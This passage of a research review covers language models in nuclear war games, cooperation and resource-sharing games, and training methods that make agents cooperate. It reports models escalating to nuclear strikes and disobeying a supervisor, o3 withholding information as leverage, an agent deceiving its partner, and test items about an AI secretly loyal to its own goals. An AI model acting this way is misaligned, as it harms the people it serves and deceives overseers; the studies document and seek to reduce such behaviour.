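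Payne recorded how often each model reached four levels of escalation:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action that an accident then escalated, so the last column makes it look more reckless than it was. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, which it did by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

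GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six out of eight. Claude escalated to about the same level in both conditions, but it won all six games without a deadline and only two of six with one. A model that is losing as the deadline approaches resembles the declining party in a commitment problem, because waiting can only make its position worse. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

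The ladder included eight ways to de-escalate by giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Models sometimes reduced their violence, but in roughly 650 decisions, none used any of these eight options. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which happened in 6.9% of decisions.

Payne did not test an instruction to compromise, and leaves the effect of prompting to future research. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Elbaum and Panter's result, but it suggests that asking a model to reflect may not be enough to prevent escalation. Payne's procedure required each model to assess the risk of miscalculation before acting, and to justify its action given the move it expected from its rival. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then, on the same turn, escalated to threatening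 strategic strikes. The planning prompt, which asked for similar reflection, was only half as effective as the one that named de-escalation as the subject.

The rules also discouraged concessions. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Territory was zero-sum, so no division could leave both sides better off, unlike in the earlier contest over 100 units. The prompts added pressure by describing one leader as highly tolerant of risk and, in some scenarios, by warning that an opportunity might not come again. The models' failure to make concessions is therefore good evidence of how they play to win, but weak evidence that they would refuse a settlement that benefited both sides.

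### How much the wording matters

A one-sentence instruction is dependable only if other sentences in the prompt do not easily cancel it. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. With variations, the scenarios yielded 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

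In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended one of the two nuclear options in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so in 23%. Nearly all of these answers recommended threatening nuclear force rather than using it. A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

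The researchers then added sentences saying that the crisis endangered the state's survival and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect. Averaged over all models, 31% of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be appropriate, since nuclear states have different doctrines. They did not test any sentence that favoured compromise.

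Their results also suggest that a low temperature may not always reduce escalation. Gemini was the most consistent model, with all five of its answers agreeing on 72% of escalation prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which reduces escalation only if that answer is peaceful.

The largest effects of wording come from a study that compared prompts in different languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision at the end of a fictional contest over a resource. The model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, which could win immediately by launching them, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each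 version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was winning comfortably. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. The gap was much smaller when launching was the only way to avoid defeat, at 97% in English and 90% in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 was also more restrained in Japanese when it was winning. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

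A follow-up experiment is especially relevant to prompts that ask for reflection. In the case where Claude Sonnet was already winning, Touchent added an instruction to write all of its analysis in English. The launch rate rose from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Touchent's explanation is that deliberate analysis in English pushed the model towards treating the decision as a problem of strategic optimisation.

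This fits the results of the reflection prompts in the Mistral game, where the effect depended heavily on what the model was asked to think about. In Touchent's English runs without the added instruction, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so this does not prove that the moral words caused the restraint. But a general request to think carefully could plausibly increase escalation, and an operator would only find out by testing the exact prompt.

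### From the game to a real crisis

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its behavior in any one of them would have been a badly misleading guide to its behavior in the others. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation answers. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline. In Touchent's contest, it launched in every English run, including those where it was already winning. These situations differ in important ways, above all in whether the other side can retaliate, but a real crisis would probably differ from all three by more than they differ from each other.

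Payne gives some reasons to take war games seriously. Given the same scenarios, the models behaved in recognisably different ways, and the differences held whichever of the two states a model led. They also resembled the differences between earlier models from the same companies in simpler games. This suggests that the games measure something about the models themselves, but it is much better evidence for comparing models than for predicting how often any of them would use nuclear weapons.

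Calling the situation a game may change a model's answer. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. An operator who asked directly for such advice might therefore get a refusal, so games may exaggerate the danger. They could also understate it, because invented countries and a fixed list of actions leave out most of the confusion of a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of game framing by not telling the models they were in a simulation, although naming the countries after colours made this easy to guess.

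There is also little basis for comparing the models with people. Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, and they stress that multiple-choice questions do not approximate real use. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious than their models were, but their experiment had no human players. A score of 2.76 is clearly better than 6.37, but without a human comparison nobody can say whether it is good enough to trust. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method currently exists to verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation in military use.

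In practice, models are more likely to advise officials than to launch weapons themselves, so the danger would come from the options they suggest. Every model in the benchmark recommended nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, and an official who regularly sees such threats listed as reasonable options may come to regard them as ordinary. The de-escalation prompt could help, since it shifted Mistral's choices towards peaceful actions. But Elbaum and Panter did not include human decision-makers, so the prompt's effect on an official's final choice remains unknown.

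### When the operator omits the instruction

The effect of a prompt lasts only as long as the operator keeps using it. If an official opens a new session without the extra sentence, the original behaviour returns. In the Mistral game, the escalation score would then more than double, and there would be at least five times as many violent actions.

Partial adoption would weaken the benefit further. Suppose half of the governments in a crisis use the de-escalation prompt, and it cuts their violent actions by 80%. If all the governments were equally violent before and the others do not change their behaviour, the total number of violent actions falls by 40%. But the others may well escalate more. In Payne's games without a deadline, rival models came to predict that GPT-5.2 would probably show restraint, and they escalated against it because they expected few consequences. A government that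 expected similar treatment would have a reason to delete the instruction, especially when it was losing and short of time. GPT-5.2 became most dangerous under those same conditions.

Keeping the instruction in place might not be enough when a deadline approaches. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, though he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. If a deadline can override restraint learned in training, it may also override a 50-word instruction in a prompt. Neither Payne nor Elbaum and Panter tested such an instruction under a deadline. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also mentions simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes.

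A company that supplies a model to governments could include the instruction in the default settings, so that it applies even when users forget it or never think about prompts. This would take little effort, but it would not stop a government that wanted a more aggressive adviser. Mistral's model has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it with any instructions they like, including instructions to escalate.

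## Prompts and small rule changes in shared tasks

Agents that work for the same company or share a budget have more to gain from cooperating than the rival governments in a war game do. Researchers have tested whether adding a sentence to the prompt or slightly changing the rules helps groups of language models work together better when they share a task or resource.

### Two experiments from 2024

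The donation experiment that McCluskey cited as a precedent is the Donor Game from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half of them decide how much to give to a partner they will never meet again, and the partner receives double that amount. All the agents end up richer if everyone gives, but each one gains by keeping its own units. Donors can see how generous their partner has recently been. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, GPT-4o became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little.

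Each group consisted of copies of a single model, but cooperation still failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group that starts below some threshold will inevitably end in mutual defection. They also changed the rules by adding two sentences that let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude punished recipients in 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than without the option, while Gemini punished them in 14% and ended up much poorer.

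*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches and then talk, after which the remaining fish double, up to the limit. A full lake can therefore sustain a total catch of 50 tons a month. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for 12 months in 53% of runs, while most of the smaller models exhausted it within a month or two.

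Piatti and colleagues then added a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", and the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the prompt also told the agents the sustainable limit as a number. When models had to choose a catch without group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. The prompt may therefore have helped by doing a calculation for the models rather than by making them consider others. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. This fits the explanation that the smaller models lacked the number, although the study ran each version only three times.

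### A task in which helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies a setting in which agents lose nothing by cooperating. Ten copies of one model play employees of a company for 20 rounds. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can send as many messages as they like, and they keep a copy of anything they share. Only the agent that submits a task earns the $10,000 for it, so an agent neither gains nor loses by sharing. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the total revenue.

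The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as possible. Each agent can then finish two tasks every two rounds, so 10 agents can finish 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204, because the agents needed fewer requests as information spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, o3-mini 103 and OpenAI's more capable o3 only 34. Yadav and colleagues found no significant correlation between general ability and performance, but with eight models they could have detected only a very strong one.

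To separate incompetence from unwillingness to help, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, ordinary code requested every missing piece, and the models only had to reply and submit tasks. The researchers interpreted a low score in this version as a failure to cooperate. In the other, code answered every request truthfully, so a low score meant the models were bad at asking or submitting.

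They also tested three interventions without automating anything:

- The protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks immediately.
- The bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information it truthfully shared.
- The reduced-information version hid the other agents' revenues and public system messages. It also removed each agent's record of its own earlier private thoughts.

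The table gives the tasks completed in each version as a percentage of the 204 that the simple program completed.

| Model | Original | Code makes requests | Code sends replies | Protocol | Bonus | Reduced information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
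| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |

### Unwilling or unable to help

The clearest case of unwillingness is o3, which did almost perfectly when code sent the replies and badly when it had to send them itself. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. Under the rules, o3 had nothing to bargain for, since the other agents could share without losing anything. But those agents were also copies of o3, so an agent that expected them to demand a trade may well have been right. Yadav and colleagues mention other experiments in which reasoning models contributed less to a common fund.

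They reach the same conclusion about o3-mini, but on much weaker evidence. The model's score fell from 50% to 17% when code made the requests, and unwillingness to share cannot explain the drop. In the original version, o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests truthfully, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. With automated requests, it also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%. The stream of automatic requests may have distracted it. GPT-5-mini's score also fell, so a low score with automated requests does not by itself prove that a model is unwilling to help.

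The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which is consistent with o3 withholding information because it earned nothing by sharing. The bonus was fairly large, though. A task can require four pieces of information from other agents, so the bonuses could total $4,000 on a task worth $10,000, and the money came from outside the group. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, even though its results in the automated versions had suggested that it was unwilling to cooperate. The protocol may have improved both willingness and ability, since it told agents to send information as well as how to ask for it.

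Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem to o3. It shared readily but was bad at asking. Its score rose from 30% to 86% when code sent the requests automatically, but only to 37% when the model was instructed to ask. Once an operator knows which step fails, automating it with a few lines of code may therefore help far more than adding an instruction. But this depends on the right action always being the same, so code that answers every request would be a poor choice for an agent that holds trade secrets.

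Reducing the information agents received had the most uneven effect. Yadav and colleagues suggest that it made some models less competitive but deprived Claude Sonnet 4 of useful signals about the group's progress. Claude's decline is uncertain, because each version had only five runs and the margins of error overlap. Claude also lost its own earlier notes, which could have hurt it regardless of what it knew about the other agents.

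### Disclosure when interests conflict

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents each try to maximise their own reward. Each has private projects that require different combinations of resources, such as wood, stone and gold. They exchange up to five messages each and then buy from a shared supply at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource (an overdraw), both earn nothing for that round. A game lasts four rounds.

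The researchers measured conflict by dividing the highest reward the pair could earn together by the sum of what each could earn with the whole supply. If each could earn 20 with the whole supply but the pair could earn only 20 together, the ratio is 0.5, the highest level of conflict in the experiment. They used only scenarios that every model could solve on its own with full information, so the failures came from the interaction. At a ratio of 0.5, exchanging messages raised the pairs' earnings from 18% to 63% of the best possible joint reward.

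Yao and colleagues then tested two additions to the prompt in high-conflict games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, they told the agents to begin each round by sharing the requirements and rewards of their projects and asking the other side to do the same. Overdraws fell from 28.7% of rounds to 17.5%, and the share of rounds with the best joint outcome rose from 20.7% to 28.8%. In the other, they told the agents to reason about the other side's goals and use their conclusions in their strategy. With this prompt, only 16.3% of rounds reached the best joint outcome.

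Each prompt was tested in 20 games, or 80 rounds. The drop to 16.3% means that 13 rounds were optimal, compared with about 17 at the original rate, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives little reason to think the reasoning prompt helps, but it doesn't show that the prompt does harm. The improvement from disclosure also needs to be replicated, especially with other models.

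Yao and colleagues think the harm, if real, comes from excessive deliberation, which distracts agents from carrying out their own plans. The prompt's wording may also have encouraged the agents to outmanoeuvre each other, because it drew attention to conflicts of interest and their goal was to maximise their own rewards. In the war games, the effect of asking a model to reflect also depended on what it was told to think about.

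In a further test of 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the researchers gave both agents full details of each other's projects at the start. Overdraws fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, but the share of optimal rounds did not improve. The agents tended to settle on an early plan and keep it. After an acceptable but suboptimal round, they repeated the same purchases 47% of the time, up from 23%.

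The agents also abandoned public commitments about as often as before, in roughly 14% of rounds. Some appeared to forget a division they had proposed, and others switched to a more profitable plan after their partner had agreed. Disclosure reduces private information but does not address the commitment problem. A prompt that discourages breach of contract would more directly target broken promises.

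### Why the same sentence has different effects

The agents in the free-sharing task already had a general instruction to cooperate, but o3 still treated information as something to trade. The more successful prompts specified an action or a quantity, with instructions to send what others requested, share one's own projects first, or stay below a set catch. They left the model less to work out and less room to fall back on habits such as o3's bargaining.

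This also helps explain why a prompt may transfer badly between models. An instruction is useful only if it supplies something the model lacks and can use. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost nothing from the protocol because it already followed most of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little because it still did not ask well after being told to ask. The punishment option in the Donor Game did harm because Gemini used it far too often. An operator who changes models would need to test the prompt again.

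The effect of a sentence can also change with the situation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) found this using an extension of GovSim in which agents could write binding rules as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, allowing such rules raised the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could yield only 28 units a round and the five agents needed 35, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Adding a reserve of 100 units that the agents could vote to distribute raised the share to 27.5%.

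Rehm also asked models to vote on a law that would remove one agent from the group. A single sentence of framing could raise support for the voter's own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Support under five versions of the prompt differed by at most nine percentage points when fish were plentiful, but by nearly 90 when there were too few to feed everyone. An operator who tested the prompt only when fish were plentiful might conclude that the wording hardly mattered.

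Most of these experiments gave every agent the same prompt, but different owners may not agree to use the same one. Piatti and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when one owner refuses. They let four GPT-4o agents manage a resource for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full 12 months fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the better runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

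## Fine-tuning and training documents

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike a prompt. Developers can give a model examples of cooperative behaviour to imitate, or let it play games and reward the choices they want. Before fine-tuning, they can also change the documents from which the model learns how AIs behave. Similar training could instil surrogate goals, risk aversion or written rules of conduct.

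### How a long memory erodes cooperation

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate better when they remember more of their past dealings. Game theory suggests they could, because a player who remembers a betrayal can punish it in later rounds.

The researchers had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They told the agents to maximise their total reward over the long run, and that another round was very likely to follow. They tested seven models in four social dilemmas:

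- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game, in which three players each choose between helping the group and helping themselves;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a claim and gains by slightly undercutting the other;
- a trust game, in which both players do well if they can rely on each other.

In each run, the agents could see a fixed number of past rounds, between 0 and 80. Agents with no history tended to defect. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation was highest with a short history and fell as the history grew. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with a history of two rounds and 21% of the time with a history of 80. The cooperation rate of the larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 4% in the public goods game, but the model always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with a history of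 at least one round. Liu and colleagues classed the other ten combinations as immune, though somewhat loosely, since they included Qwen2.5-Coder in the trust game, where cooperation dipped to 90%.

A long memory may reduce cooperation because a single defection provokes retaliation, and the agent keeps seeing both for many rounds. An experiment tested this by replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered even though the prompt stayed the same length, so the content of the history matters more than its length. Falsified records would be a poor remedy, because an agent that relied on them could not recognise a partner that had actually cheated.

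### Imitating forward-looking reasoning

The agents wrote down their reasoning before each choice. In this reasoning, Liu and colleagues counted words about the future, such as "reputation", "long-term" and "forgive", and words about risk and past behaviour, such as "betray", "exploit" and "pattern". When agents could see 80 rounds, forward-looking words made up 50% of the words counted in the immune combinations and 34% in the others.

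The difference in vocabulary might have been a by-product of cooperation, so the researchers tried to change the vocabulary directly. They collected reasoning from the public goods game and selected passages rich in forward-looking deliberation, regardless of the action that followed, but 98% of the selected passages ended in cooperation. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games, to imitate these passages. The training added a small set of new weights, called an adapter, and left the original weights unchanged.

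The table shows how often the model cooperated. The three games other than the public goods game were new to the adapter.

| Game | Original, 2 rounds visible | Original, 80 rounds visible | Fine-tuned, 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 74.9% | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 25.2% | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 37.8% | 34.8% | 100% |

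Fine-tuning raised cooperation by much more than a long memory had reduced it. In the trust game, the longer history had lowered Mistral's cooperation by only 3 percentage points, and fine-tuning raised it by 65. The model's scores on general knowledge and coding tests stayed about the same, and its score on a mathematics test rose slightly. Results were least stable in the traveller's dilemma, where players ended up repeatedly undercutting each other in 12% to 25% of runs at some memory lengths.

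Because nearly all the training passages ended in cooperation, the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Liu and colleagues argue that it did not just memorise the label of an action, because the cooperative choice had a different label in the traveller's dilemma and the labels used in the prisoner's dilemma never appeared in training. But the model could still have learned a broader habit of picking whatever is best for the group, without thinking any harder about the future. If a partner never reciprocates, an agent that cooperates for the sake of future rewards should stop, but an agent with a blanket habit of helping might not. Games between copies of the fine-tuned model cannot distinguish the two, because both kinds of agent would cooperate almost every time.

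Developers can also compute the examples instead of selecting them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) wrote one formula for a purely self-interested player and another for a morally motivated one. They calculated the best choices under each formula in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. Developers using this method know exactly which preference the examples express, whereas examples selected for their style may also teach the model something unintended.

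### Rewards for moral behaviour

Imitation requires somebody to supply good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used this method on a small language model that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They compared the ordinary payoff of the game with rewards that express a moral principle:

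- The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The deontological reward, based on a duty not to betray, is a fixed penalty whenever the agent defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise.

Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while if only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Under the utilitarian reward, which is the sum of both players' points, an agent facing a cooperator gets 6 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. The agent should therefore always cooperate, even with a partner that never does.

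The deontological reward allows the agent to defect against a partner that has just defected, but it gives the agent no reason to start cooperating again, because two agents that defect against each other forever never incur the penalty. Tennant and colleagues also tested a combination of this penalty with the ordinary payoff, which gives the agent some stake in the outcome of the game.

Training on moral rewards could undo a selfish strategy that the agent had learned earlier. Some of the strategies also carried over to four other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar to show that the agent had learned a general principle. This objection seems fair, since four variations on a two-choice game are quite different from a negotiation in words, where the agent first has to work out what counts as a betrayal.

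### Training an agent to reciprocate

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) includes communication in one of its three games, Trust-and-Split. Two players divide coins in each round. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims exceed the supply, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims.

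Suppose two players divide 10 coins each round, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player has the winning hand about half the time. If both always claim everything, they get 5 coins each and average 27.5 per round. If the player with the losing hand always leaves the coins to the other, both average 50. But a player who always claims everything against a partner who gives way on losing hands averages 52.5, so a player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner.

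Piche and colleagues trained models from several families in the ordinary way, rewarding each agent for its own payoff. Every model became greedy in all three games, including some that had started out fairly cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other honestly which hand they held and then tried to take all the coins. The researchers also rewarded agents for the sum of both payoffs, the same as Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward. These agents earned almost the maximum with each other, but greedy agents exploited them badly.

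Earlier researchers had tried to avoid both outcomes with opponent-aware learning, in which an agent takes into account that its partner is also learning and that the agent's choices affect what the partner learns. Agents trained with LOLA, a 2018 algorithm of this kind, learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with partners that cooperated and defecting against those that defected. But LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters in the model, which makes it impractical for language models.

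Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper successor called Advantage Alignment. Its basic quantity is the advantage, written A, which measures how much better a player did after an action than it could have expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens each of agent 1's actions in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

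A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to older rounds. The term in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done recently.

With β set to 1 and γ ignored for simplicity, suppose that leaving coins to the partner has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 2 for the partner. If agent 1's recent advantages add up to 3, the total is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and training makes the generous action more likely in that situation. If they add up to −3, the total is −1 + 2 × (−3) = −7, and training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns to be generous when recent interactions have gone well for it and to withhold help when they have not.

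A run of bad hands could also make the relationship look bad. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared games with the same random deals, so that luck largely cancelled out. They also had the agent play against older versions of itself so that it wouldn't adapt only to the latest version's habits.

The table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B:

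| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for the sum | Rewarded for the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Rewarded for the sum | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewarded for the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

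Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained less from cooperation but were much better protected against greedy partners, to whom they lost only a little. They also took advantage of partners who cooperated unconditionally, so the method teaches reciprocity but not much generosity. Prompting an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two more complex games.

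The clearest benefit appeared when a partner could learn. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against GPT-OSS-120B, with the larger model's weights fixed. The agent gradually learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the model accepted. A selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent instead learned that cooperating earned it the most reward. Releasing an Advantage Alignment agent could therefore improve the behaviour of other developers' agents, if those agents kept learning from their encounters with it.

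The method is still unreliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs ended with the model behaving greedily. All three runs on another model, Olmo 3, used the same settings and broke down after about 400 training steps, when the model began to produce malformed text. The researchers had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so doing that might improve the results. The training also requires access to both players' rewards, which is easy when one developer trains copies of its own model but unlikely when two competitors train their models against each other.

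Self-other overlap, the earlier idea that McCluskey mentions, changes a model's internal activity instead of its payoffs. Developers fine-tune the model to process statements about itself and about others more similarly, hoping to make it less inclined to deceive others. Even if that succeeded, a bargaining agent would still need to learn when to stop trusting a partner who deceives it.

### Documents that shape what an AI expects of itself

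McCluskey worried about training data full of text about hostile AIs. Language models learn to predict text, so when a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, it may partly predict what such an assistant would do from the descriptions of AIs in its training data. If most of those AIs lie or seize power, the model can come to behave the same way.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), varying the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained further models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly. These documents included research papers,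 news articles and film summaries, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. One question asked whether an AI designing its successor would make the successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They had generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks.

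The researchers also gave the models ordinary post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. For the models in the last two rows, they added the synthetic documents only at the end, during one billion tokens of extra training.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
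|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has never read about such decisions has not learned how to handle them, while their documents often describe an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it. For McCluskey's proposal, this suggests that developers need not remove every story about treacherous AIs. Removing them all would be difficult and might help less than writing better stories.

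The effect of documents about misaligned AIs depended on when the model read them. Placing them at the end of training raised the final rate, but spreading them throughout training lowered the rate after post-training from 35% to 27%. This pattern does not fit a simple theory in which models copy whatever they read most often. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, though they say several of their results have no clear explanation.

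Adding stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, reduced misalignment much less than the direct documents did. The stories contained a lot of plot and scenery and rarely involved the kinds of decisions in the test, while the direct documents closely resembled the test questions. The good results on the textbook questions make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-choice format. Better answers to these questions also do not guarantee better behaviour by an agent that acts over many steps.

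A full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and about $35,000. The late version added about 0.2% more tokens, which would cost less than $100 if computing costs grow in proportion, not counting the cost of generating the documents. Training a frontier model costs far more, but the proportion could remain small. The loss in ability was more noticeable, with average scores on seven benchmarks falling from 49% to between 45% and 47%. A frontier developer might find even a 2-point loss hard to accept, though Tice and colleagues expect better data mixtures to reduce it.

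The benefit looks less certain in comparison with OLMo-3, a publicly available model of similar size trained without these documents. After its own post-training, OLMo-3 chose the misaligned answer 15% of the time, about as often as the models trained on documents about aligned AIs. Its training differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the documents' effect. Still, a developer with good post-training may gain less from the documents than the drop from 35% to 13% suggests.

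### Documents about AIs negotiating with AIs

Tice and colleagues did not report any test of AIs negotiating with other AIs. Their questions covered dangers such as deception, power-seeking and an AI's efforts to preserve its goals. The results support the idea that training documents can change a model's predictions of its own behavior, but they do not establish that examples of AIs merging their goals or keeping treaties would make real agents settle their conflicts.

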